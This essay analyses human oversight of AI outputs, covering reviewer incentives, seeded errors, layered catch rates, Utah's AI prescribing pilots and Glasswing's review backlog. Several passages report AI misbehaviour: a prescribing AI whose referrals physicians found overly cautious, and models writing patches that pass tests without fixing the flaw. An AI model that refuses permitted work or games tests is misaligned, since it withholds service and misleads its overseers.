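Reviewers miss errors through lapses of attention or judgment, but also because careful reading is work, and someone who finds nothing wrong for days might reasonably stop doing it. Managers can't easily see how carefully someone reads, so the natural solution is to pay for correct results. Bastani and Cachon showed in 2025 that this becomes increasingly expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version and proposes a remedy.

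In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs them c(e) and catches an error with probability q(e). The final output is then correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e)).

In the simplest version, q(e) = e, so half effort catches half of the errors, and c(e) = e²/2. If the company pays R for every correct output, effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by pRe. The reviewer picks the effort that maximizes pRe − e²/2, which is e = pR.

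To get an effort of 0.5 from someone checking an AI that is wrong 3% of the time, the company has to pay about 17 units per correct output. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, the company has to pay 500 units. It pays this in almost every case, because almost all outputs are correct whether or not anyone reads them.

More complicated payment rules have the same problem. Yin and colleagues consider any scheme in which pay depends only on which outputs were correct and never falls when more of them are correct. This includes random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and payment for agreeing with other reviewers. As p approaches zero, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit. With simple payments, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For the general case, they prove only a much slower minimum rate of growth, proportional to log(1/p) if the reviewer values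 money at face value, so a more complicated scheme might be much cheaper than a simple one.

The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. In theory the company could fine people for missed errors instead, but in the example the fine would have to be 500 units for a single mistake, and few clerks would take a job on those terms.

The way out is to make some of the errors on purpose. The company plants a seeded error in a share ρ of the cases and pays a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects. Now the reviewer maximizes ρbe − e²/2, which gives

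e = ρb.

(If a reviewer doesn't value money at face value, b is what the bonus is worth to them.) Seeding 2% of cases and setting b to 25 gives an effort of 0.5. Effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate p, so the incentive stays the same as the AI improves.

Suppose reading an invoice with full care costs a clerk $1 more in effort than approving it without checking. Full effort costs half a unit in the model, so a unit is $2 and the bonus is $50 per corrected invoice. A clerk who reviews 400 invoices a month would receive eight seeded ones, correct four and earn $200 in bonuses. To get full effort, the company would have to double the bonus to $100. The clerk would then correct all eight and earn $800, so doubling the effort would quadruple what the company pays.

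This formula isn't suitable for setting salaries, because effort doesn't come in units and few people weigh each invoice against its expected bonus. Yin and colleagues used real survey and protein data in their experiments but assumed that reviewers respond as the model predicts, so the experiments don't test whether real people do. The general idea has some independent support. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when some targets earned larger rewards than others, although how often a target appeared still had a stronger effect than the size of its reward.

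The scheme also fails if reviewers can recognize the seeded cases, because they can then work hard on those and skim the rest. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI really made and someone later corrected. Altering the AI's correct answers instead is easier to do in bulk but may leave a recognizable pattern. Reused invoices need some care, since a March invoice is easy to spot in the November queue. The bonus should be for the right correction, because a clerk paid for raising flags could collect every bonus by flagging everything.

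### Seeded errors at the airport

Airport security has used seeded errors for years. In a system called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that the threat was fake. In the American system Becker and colleagues describe, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take extra training.

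Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor people. Becker and colleagues tested whether seeding also helps people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. They did 250 ordinary trials without feedback, and 10% of those contained a T. In one condition, the researchers scattered another 50 trials among them, all with a T and followed by feedback. The students then found more of the T's in the ordinary trials, with no increase in false alarms. Putting the trials with feedback into a single block, half of them with a T, worked about as well.

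Later experiments found that when students had to look for both T's and O's, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the seeded trials. Eye tracking suggested that students looked first at shapes resembling the seeded letter, rather than inspecting more of the picture. If a company seeds only wrong totals, its clerks will therefore get better at finding wrong totals, but not necessarily other errors. It should also seed the most harmful kinds of error, even if they rarely occur naturally.

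The last experiment indicated that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback. In the first experiment, the extra trials raised the share of trials with a T from 10% to 25%. Adding 2% to a queue in which 3% of invoices are wrong raises the share of wrong invoices to only about 5%, which may not feel very different to reviewers. So seeding 2% might be enough to support a bonus, or to measure the catch rate over several months, but it might not do much to keep people alert.

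*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding, or inserting known cases among the images, didn't detect more cancers than having two people screen each image. Seeding could still be attractive where a second reader for every case is too expensive.

Clerks will miss some of the seeded errors, so in a payment system, code has to remove every seeded invoice before the payments go out. Otherwise the company will lose money by paying those invoices.

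### Designing the reviewer's job

Reviewers need a source to check against that didn't come from the model. For invoices, this means the original page, the order and the delivery note, not the model's summary of them. The evidence is reasonably good, though mostly indirect. The physicians' assisted judgments got worse, while their unaided ones did not, and the programmers who fixed silent defects usually did so by testing a requirement themselves.

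It is less clear whether to show reviewers the model's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Some worked alone, and GPT-4 gave the others either a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, while the other two formats gave no clear improvement.

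Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, about 30% of the radiologists who saw its reasoning followed the diagnosis, compared with 25% to 31% of those who saw the diagnosis alone. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), which accounts for some of the gain. The list of five diagnoses was the worst format for catching errors, with 63% to 80% of radiologists following a wrong diagnosis at the top.

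A model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and other studies also found no clear benefit from showing reviewers its reasoning. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that revealing a model's reasoning didn't reduce the harm from its biased answers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians using a biased AI were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

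Giving the reviewer a reason to doubt the answer looks more promising. In another randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers calculated the ratings and lights from the judgments of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but because it saw all the cues together, we can't tell which of them mattered. Different models also often make the same mistakes, so a wrong answer could get a green light, which could make reviewers less careful.

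The invoice company can do better than a traffic light, because its code can report exactly which check failed. A message such as "net amount and tax don't add up to the total" shows the clerk which part of the page to check, help that most of the programmers lacked. The message should name the problem without proposing a new value, or the clerk will be tempted to accept that too.

There is less evidence for varying the work. None of these experiments tested letting clerks alternate between reading invoices and telephoning suppliers, though the idea seems sensible. The closest evidence is that bursts of frequent errors helped people find rare ones, and that the programmers' alertness seemed to fade after a single correct task. Both findings suggest that the mix of right and wrong cases matters more than the variety of tasks. If the company has to choose, it should start by keeping obviously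 correct invoices out of the queue.

The evidence for seeding errors is stronger, at least for simple visual searches. The company could start by seeding a few errors from each expensive category and telling clerks about it, since the bonus only works if they know. It should also show them the errors they missed. The programmers improved after seeing their results, and even if practice explains some of that, the clerks will learn which mistakes the model makes.

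A reviewer who suspects a problem with the whole batch needs the authority to stop it. The evidence for this comes from accidents and common sense, not from trials. The Therac-25's operators, for instance, had grown used to restarting the machine after it stopped. Pay also matters, because a clerk paid per invoice loses money by stopping.

Authority doesn't help if nobody notices the problem, and most of the physicians didn't notice that the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. Each saw only their own 40 cases, but code can track all reviewers' corrections together. If clerks normally correct two invoices in 100 but have corrected ten of the first 100 today, code should hold the rest of the batch until someone finds out why.

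## Measuring the whole system and reducing review in stages

Once a company has estimated how many errors its code, routing and reviewers each catch, it can calculate how many get past all of them. Suppose a large company processes 10,000 invoices a day and its model gets 300 of them wrong. The company wants at most ten to still be wrong after all checks and reviews, which is a residual error rate of 0.1%. These figures and the rates below are invented.

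Code checks every invoice. It flags 180 of the 300 errors (a catch rate of 60%) and 97 of the 9,700 correct invoices (a false-alarm rate of 1%). All 277 flagged invoices go to clerks. The other 9,723 still contain 120 errors, so the company also sends clerks the tenth with the lowest confidence scores. Those 972 invoices contain 90 of the 120 errors.

The clerks correct 95% of the flagged errors because the code shows them which check failed. They catch only 70% of the errors in the low-confidence group, where they have no such hint.

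| Group | Invoices | Errors | Corrected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 277 | 180 | 171 | 9 |
| Low confidence | 972 | 90 | 63 | 27 |
| Never reviewed | 8,751 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 234 | 66 |

The workflow gets 99.34% of invoices right, with 1,249 reviews a day. That is much better than 97%, but the 66 remaining errors are still more than six times the target. Even perfect clerks wouldn't meet the target, because 30 errors never reach them.

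Reviewing every invoice could leave more errors uncorrected, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. About one in 11 invoices in the low-confidence group is wrong, compared with one in 81 of all unflagged invoices. If the clerks' catch rate on unflagged errors falls from 70% to 50%, they miss 60 of the 120. Adding the nine flagged errors they miss brings the total to 69, so the company would pay for eight times as many reviews and end up with three more errors.

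It could be worse than that, because clerks also introduce errors into some correct invoices. If they do this to one in 200, they add about five errors when they review the smaller queue and about 48 when they review every invoice.

Better code helps much more:

| Change | Errors left | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 1,249 |
| Clerks catch every error they see | 30 | 1,249 |
| Clerks review everything and catch 50% of unflagged errors | 69 | 10,000 |
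| Code catches 90% of errors | 28 | 1,330 |
| Code catches 90%, and the model is right 99% of the time | 9 | 1,170 |

In general, let c be the code's catch rate, r the share of the remaining errors that routing sends to clerks, h₁ the clerks' catch rate on flagged errors and h₂ their catch rate on the others. The share of the model's errors that survives is

c(1 − h₁) + (1 − c)(1 − rh₂).

With the original rates this is 0.22, which leaves 66 of the 300 errors. Raising c to 0.9 lowers it to 0.0925, which leaves about 28. This is probably a little optimistic, since it assumes that clerks and routing do as well as before on the errors that better code still misses. Even if the code flagged all 300 errors, the clerks would still leave 5% of them, so better code alone can't bring the total below 15.

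### Why multiplying catch rates is misleading

Multiplying the code's miss rate by the clerks' miss rate gives the share of errors that both miss only if the clerks miss the same share of the errors the code misses as they do of all errors. Suppose the code misses 40% of errors, and clerks reading without the code's flags miss 20% of a random sample of the model's errors. If that condition holds, both would miss 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of errors, or 24 a day.

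This is right only if clerks do as well on the errors the code misses as on the ones it catches, and often they won't. A total that doesn't add up is easy for code to catch and fairly easy for a clerk, but a plausible wrong invoice number gets past both. The clerks' 80% catch rate could be an average of 90% on errors the code catches and 65% on errors it misses. Clerks would then miss 35% of the 120 errors the code misses, so 42 invoices would get through with errors instead of 24.

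If the two miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the probability that both miss an error is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

In the example ρ is only about 0.3, but the same correlation increases the combined miss rate by a much larger factor when each layer misses few errors. Two layers that each miss 1% of errors should together miss one in 10,000 if they are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, they miss about one in 330, or 30 times as many. A claim of extreme reliability therefore deserves suspicion if it comes from multiplying several small numbers.

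Measuring each layer on the cases that the earlier layers pass to it avoids the problem. The calculation for the large company does this by using separate clerk catch rates for flagged errors and the low-confidence group.

### Auditing what passed

The right answers are known here only because the example is invented. A real company would see 234 corrections a day, and the 66 remaining errors would look like correct invoices. Complaints are a poor guide to how many errors remain, because suppliers who are paid too much may not report it.

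To find the true residual error, the company has to draw a random sample of finished invoices and work out the right answers from the original documents. It should sample reviewed and unreviewed invoices separately, because errors are about eight times as common among the reviewed ones, even after the clerks' corrections.

Suppose auditors check 100 unreviewed and 20 reviewed invoices a day for 30 days:

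| Group | Audited | Errors found | Invoices a day | Estimated errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | 3,000 | 10 | 8,751 | 29 |
| Reviewed | 600 | 17 | 1,249 | 35 |

The estimate of about 64 a day is close to the true 66, but chance could have made it much higher or lower. Finding ten errors in 3,000 invoices is consistent with about 14 to 54 errors a day among the unreviewed invoices.

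The sample has to be random, because one made up of odd-looking or low-confidence invoices would leave out the model's confident mistakes.

Auditors can also miss errors, and their job is harder than the clerks' because only about one in 300 unreviewed invoices is wrong. They should therefore type the values without seeing the model's answer. If they still miss 30% of errors, the estimate will be about 30% too low. Seeded errors can show how large this shortfall is.

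The audit also shows what to fix. If most of the ten errors among the unreviewed invoices are wrong invoice numbers, the company knows to write code that checks invoice numbers next.

### After a model update

When the company changes models, the catch rates change along with the model's accuracy, because they depend on what kind of mistakes the model makes.

Suppose a new model makes 150 errors a day instead of 300. At the old catch rates, 33 would get through. But the new model may have improved mainly on blurred digits and bad arithmetic, which the code and the confidence score were already good at exposing. If the code now catches 40% of errors instead of 60%, and the low-confidence group holds half of the rest instead of three quarters, about 62 get through, only slightly fewer than the roughly 66 that got through with the old model.

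An easy first test is to run the new model on the same invoices as the old one, without acting on its answers, and have a person check only the invoices where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 250 of 10,000 invoices, and the new model is right on 170 of those and the old one on 60. The new model then makes 110 fewer errors, and the reviewer has read 250 invoices instead of 10,000 to find that out. This test won't reveal errors the two models share, so the random audit is still necessary.

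The company also has to reset its confidence threshold. A new model may produce higher confidence scores on everything, and the old threshold would then send fewer invoices to the clerks without anyone deciding that it should. After the switch, auditors should check a larger sample for a while and shrink the sample only when the results justify it.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying this kind of staged release with AI systems that prescribe medicine. A state office can suspend particular licensing rules for a company, usually for a year, while the company reports its results.

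The first prescribing pilot began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. Its AI renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It interviews the patient about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, then either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the number of permitted drugs at 191. The pilot excludes controlled substances, and the AI can't change a dose.

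The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the stages of review. It lists the measures the company must report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a later agreement with Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set pass marks.

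Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians review every case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
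| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | 10% a month |
| Agreement required to move on | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

In Nolla's first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. Moving to the next stage also requires zero serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Becker's Hospital Review describes Nolla's final sample as weekly.

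### What the stages can establish

If physicians find nothing wrong with Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 clean cases, the limit is about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, but it would be far too high for a drug where one mistake in 200 prescriptions could kill someone.

These limits also assume that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only a share d of errors, the limit after n clean cases rises to about 3/(nd). With a catch rate of 70%, the limit is about 4.3% after 100 clean cases and 0.9% after 500.

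Nolla can also move on with five disagreements in 100 cases, because it needs only 95% agreement. A system that physicians disagree with 8% of the time would still have about an 18% chance of meeting that condition. Legion's conditions are much stricter, allowing four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass the first stage 44% of the time but almost never pass the second, while a system with a rate of 0.5% would pass both about 96% of the time.

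The requirement of zero serious adverse events doesn't add much in the first stage, because two physicians approve every prescription and will probably stop the worst ones. A good record in that stage is evidence about the AI and the physicians together, but the next stage removes the physicians' approval.

In the sampling stage, the number of cases reviewed matters more than the percentage. If Nolla's AI wrote 200 prescriptions in a month, a physician would review 20 of them, and finding no errors in those 20 would rule out only an error rate above about 14%. A physician also reviews every Nolla case with a side effect or an escalation, which helps catch errors that patients notice.

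### Results from the renewal pilot

Doctronic's results for the first five months came out in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

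A second physician reviewed the recommendations that the first had not accepted, and usually thought the information was sufficient. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommendations. This figure is too high, because the second physician never reviewed the recommendations that the first had accepted. If a second reader had also objected to 9% of those, about 8% of all recommendations would have changed from accepted to disputed.

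Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. After seven months the pilot was still in its first stage. The article describes the second stage as a 10% sample, which would give far fewer reviews than checking every decision for 1,000 patients, as the agreement specifies.

The safety record is good so far, though it has the same limitation as Nolla's first stage. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its AI and the physicians as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

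Agreement with physicians is an awkward basis for a release. State of Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical licensing board, that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians differ on about 9% of renewals, even an ideal system would score only around 91%, short of Legion's 98%. Psychiatric renewals may be more clear-cut. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may also go along with it, which raises agreement without making anyone safer. The state could test for this by having physicians decide a random sample of cases before they see the AI's recommendation.

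In April 2026, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members signed a letter asking for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer for the first stage, but it gives little evidence about whether later stages will be safe.

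The state has since responded to some of the criticism by starting an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data and removing one drug from the list. For Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows outside auditors to receive individual patients' data, with identities removed, so they can check the company's figures.

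Updates are a gap in the Doctronic plan. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after the findings about excessive caution. A less cautious system will approve cases that the old one passed to a physician, and the 91% agreement figure doesn't cover those cases. The company's agreement with the state counts patients from the start of the pilot and has no rule for restarting the count after such a change, though the state can modify or cancel the pilot at any time.

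An invoice company could copy these stages and improve on them. It should set numerical conditions in advance for moving forward, as Legion's agreement does, and also for returning to an earlier stage. At 10,000 invoices a day, it can gather 3,000 audited cases within weeks, which Nolla can't. In the second stage, a patient may already be using a medicine when a physician reviews the prescription, but many invoices aren't due for 30 days, so clerks can review a decision after it's made and still stop the payment.

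### What EU law requires

Utah's conditions come from individual agreements. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a general rule on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Ordinary invoice processing isn't on the Act's high-risk list.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

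- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Under amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, it applies from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

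Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that reviewers be able to notice a malfunction, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often they do. A regulator could perhaps argue that reviewers who miss most errors aren't overseeing the system "effectively", but the article sets no minimum catch rate. Other parts of the Act come closer to requiring measurement. Article 9 requires developers to test a system against metrics and probability thresholds they have set beforehand, and Article 15 requires them to declare its accuracy. Both concern the AI system rather than its reviewers, although a careful developer could test the two together.

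Article 14 sets one numerical requirement, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

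## When human review cannot keep up with volume

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes by hand, and checking a model's version takes 10. A person who checks every case can then finish at most six an hour instead of one, however fast the model is.

Corrections lower the limit on the gain. If the person has to redo one case in 20 from scratch, the average case takes 13 minutes (10 + 60/20) and the gain drops to about 4.6 times. To raise the limit, people have to check faster or check fewer cases. If doing the work takes m minutes, checking takes c minutes and people check a share q of cases, the limit is m/(qc), ignoring corrections. Checking one case in eight would raise it from 6 to 48, but errors in the other seven would get through unless code had already caught them.

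### A model with a tenth of the errors

The company in the previous section that handles 10,000 invoices a day sends 1,249 of them to clerks. At four minutes each, that is about 83 hours of reading a day. Even a much better model may not remove most of this work. Suppose a new model gets 30 invoices wrong a day instead of 300, and the code, the routing and the clerks each catch the same share of errors as before.

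| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the model makes | 300 | 30 |
| Invoices the code flags | 277 | 118 |
| Low-confidence invoices sent to clerks | 972 | 988 |
| Total reviews | 1,249 | 1,106 |
| Errors among the reviewed invoices | 270 (22%) | 27 (2.4%) |
| Errors left at the end | 66 | 7 |

The model now makes a tenth as many errors as before, but the queue is only 11% shorter because most of the invoices in it were already correct. The code still wrongly flags 1% of correct invoices, and the company still sends clerks the tenth of the rest that the model is least confident about. The clerks now read 1,079 correct invoices a day, 100 more than before.

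Seven errors would meet the company's target of ten. But a clerk now finds something wrong in one invoice in 41 instead of one in five, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. If the clerks' catch rates halve, about 18 errors remain. Even a drop of about 15%, from 95% to 81% on flagged errors and from 70% to 60% on the others, would make the company miss its target.

Reviewers may also overrate a better model. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to put into each project. A better AI improves their joint results if the worker judges its ability correctly. A worker who overrates it cuts back too far, and over some range a better AI makes the joint results worse. Workers can also stop checking without misjudging anything. In the model in *Delegation and Verification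 under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a small difference in how well two workers detect errors can lead one to check the AI's work and the other to pass it on unread. Both papers are theoretical, so the company would need to seed errors in the work its own clerks review to measure how far their catch rates fall.

The company could use the improvement to shrink the queue. If clerks read only the 118 flagged invoices, about 13 errors remain. If better code also catches 75% of errors instead of 60%, about nine remain, and clerks review 122 invoices a day. Reading time falls from 74 hours to eight. This works only if clerks still correct at least 89% of flagged errors, but finding an error in about every five or six invoices should help them do that.

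### When the volume keeps growing

So far the number of invoices has stayed at 10,000, because it depends on the company's own purchases. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals have no such control over how many submissions they receive. Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

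Naito defines the reviewing load as the number of items times the time each one needs. If the load starts at W and grows at a yearly rate g while capacity stays at C, the load exceeds capacity after

ln(C/W) / ln(1 + g)

years. Doubling the staff adds ln 2/ln(1 + g) years, which at 30% growth is only 2.6. Even cutting the load permanently by 95% buys only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left, which is why Naito would rather limit how much material enters review. The proposal would charge for review capacity according to countable features of a submission, such as its length and number of citations, so that nobody has to judge the content first.

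The growth rates are assumptions, and growth of 30% a year rarely continues for long. Capacity could also grow at a compound rate if AI keeps making reviewers faster. Still, the formula explains why hiring helps at first and then stops being enough. Institutions can instead cut the time spent on each item, but Naito cites evidence that patent examiners who get fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

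### The backlog of software flaws

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in important software. Much of that software is open source, and the people who maintain it have to deal with the reports. Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for November 2 on its public dashboard:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
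| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Maintainers fixed | 629 |

About 28,000 possible flaws had been neither reviewed by the firms nor sent straight to a maintainer. Even if the firms did all their reviewing in the seven months since the launch, clearing these at the same pace would take more than two and a half years. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

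The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers. Between September 8 and November 2, the total number of findings rose by 11,813, and the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

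The gap between 217 and 629 may be partly a delay in record-keeping, since VulnCheck notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use the models on their own products, and their private fixes don't appear in the public figures. On either count, maintainers had fixed only 4% to 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share is low partly because many reports were recent and a fix takes time to write, test and release.

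In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanning service whose findings they check themselves, which shifts the work away from Anthropic's reviewers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analyzed, Poireault reports, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. This compares poorly with the 94.2% of findings that the outside firms confirmed, but curl is only one project, and the firms' figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

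Having models write the fixes would help only if people could trust the fixes. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complicated flaws. The models often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Newer models probably do better, but until someone shows that they do, a maintainer has to review the patch as well as the report.

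### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Software teams have the same problem with their own code. In 2025, Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, compared teams using data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), and their reviews took 91% longer. The second figure measures how long a change spent in review, not how many hours people spent reading it, so we can't multiply the two to get the total workload. Teams that adopt AI may also differ in other ways. But if the same people review nearly twice as many changes, we would expect longer waits.

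Developers can misjudge the net effect. Qi and Wang cite a randomized experiment by METR in which experienced open-source developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, and still believed afterward that they had saved time. The experiment used the tools of early 2025, so the 19% is weak evidence about today's tools, but the developers' misjudgment is a good reason to measure reviewing time instead of asking people to estimate it.

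Some developers now do part of their oversight before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of people who work with coding agents, found that these developers revise the agent's plan with it, suggest solutions and set up its configuration. An hour of this preparation can prevent the same mistake in many later changes, while an hour of review covers only the changes reviewed.

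### Shops without tills

Amazon's Just Walk Out technology uses cameras and sensors to bill customers for what they take, so they can leave without stopping to pay. In April 2024, The Information reported that a team of more than 1,000 people in India had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, when Amazon's internal goal was 50 reviews per 1,000.

Amazon said this was inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labeled video to improve the system and checked only "a small minority" of visits, when the system couldn't determine with confidence what someone had bought. Amazon also denied that anyone watched shoppers live to write their receipts. Because "a small minority" isn't a specific figure, outsiders can't tell how far the true number was from 700.

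At 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, each new shop needs 14 times as much reviewing as it would at 50. Around the time of the report, Amazon removed the technology from its larger US grocery shops but kept it in smaller ones. It said customers wanted to see their spending and savings as they shopped, so we can't conclude that reviewing costs were the reason.

### How Waymo's cars ask for help

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, uses far fewer people. In February 2026 it told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. If the whole fleet were on the road, each car could get at most 84 seconds of a person's time per hour on average.

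Cruise, a former competitor, gave a similar figure. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said in 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time.

Waymo's assistants don't drive. By the company's account, a car that is unsure, for example about whether cones have closed a lane, sends a question along with its camera views. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car remains in control and can reject the suggestion. Several things make this arrangement scale:

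- The car doesn't need approval for ordinary driving, so the workload depends on the number of unusual situations and not on the number of turns and stops.
- Most questions are narrow enough to answer quickly.
- On a city street, a car can usually wait for the answer without much danger.
- Different cars normally ask at different times.

Human review fell behind in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut turned off the traffic lights. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars stopped while they waited, which added to the congestion. A company that processes invoices could face a similar backlog if a large supplier changed its layout and the code flagged every one of that supplier's invoices. Average volume is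 therefore a poor basis for deciding how many reviewers to have. The company also needs to know what happens to cases while they wait.

Human review can also fail because the system doesn't detect that it needs help. Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. When a car mistakes a closed road for an open one, nothing triggers a request for help, so adding remote assistants wouldn't solve that problem. Stopping to wait for an answer is also much more dangerous on a freeway than on a side street.

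Waymo's cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Withdrawing the system from one kind of road is crude, but it works even when the system can't detect its own errors. The invoice company could likewise stop using its system for one supplier or type of invoice until it understands a new kind of error.

### Losing the skill to review

A clerk who only approves invoices may gradually get worse at reading them. The best-known evidence for this kind of loss is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers counted only colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Each doctor had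 performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

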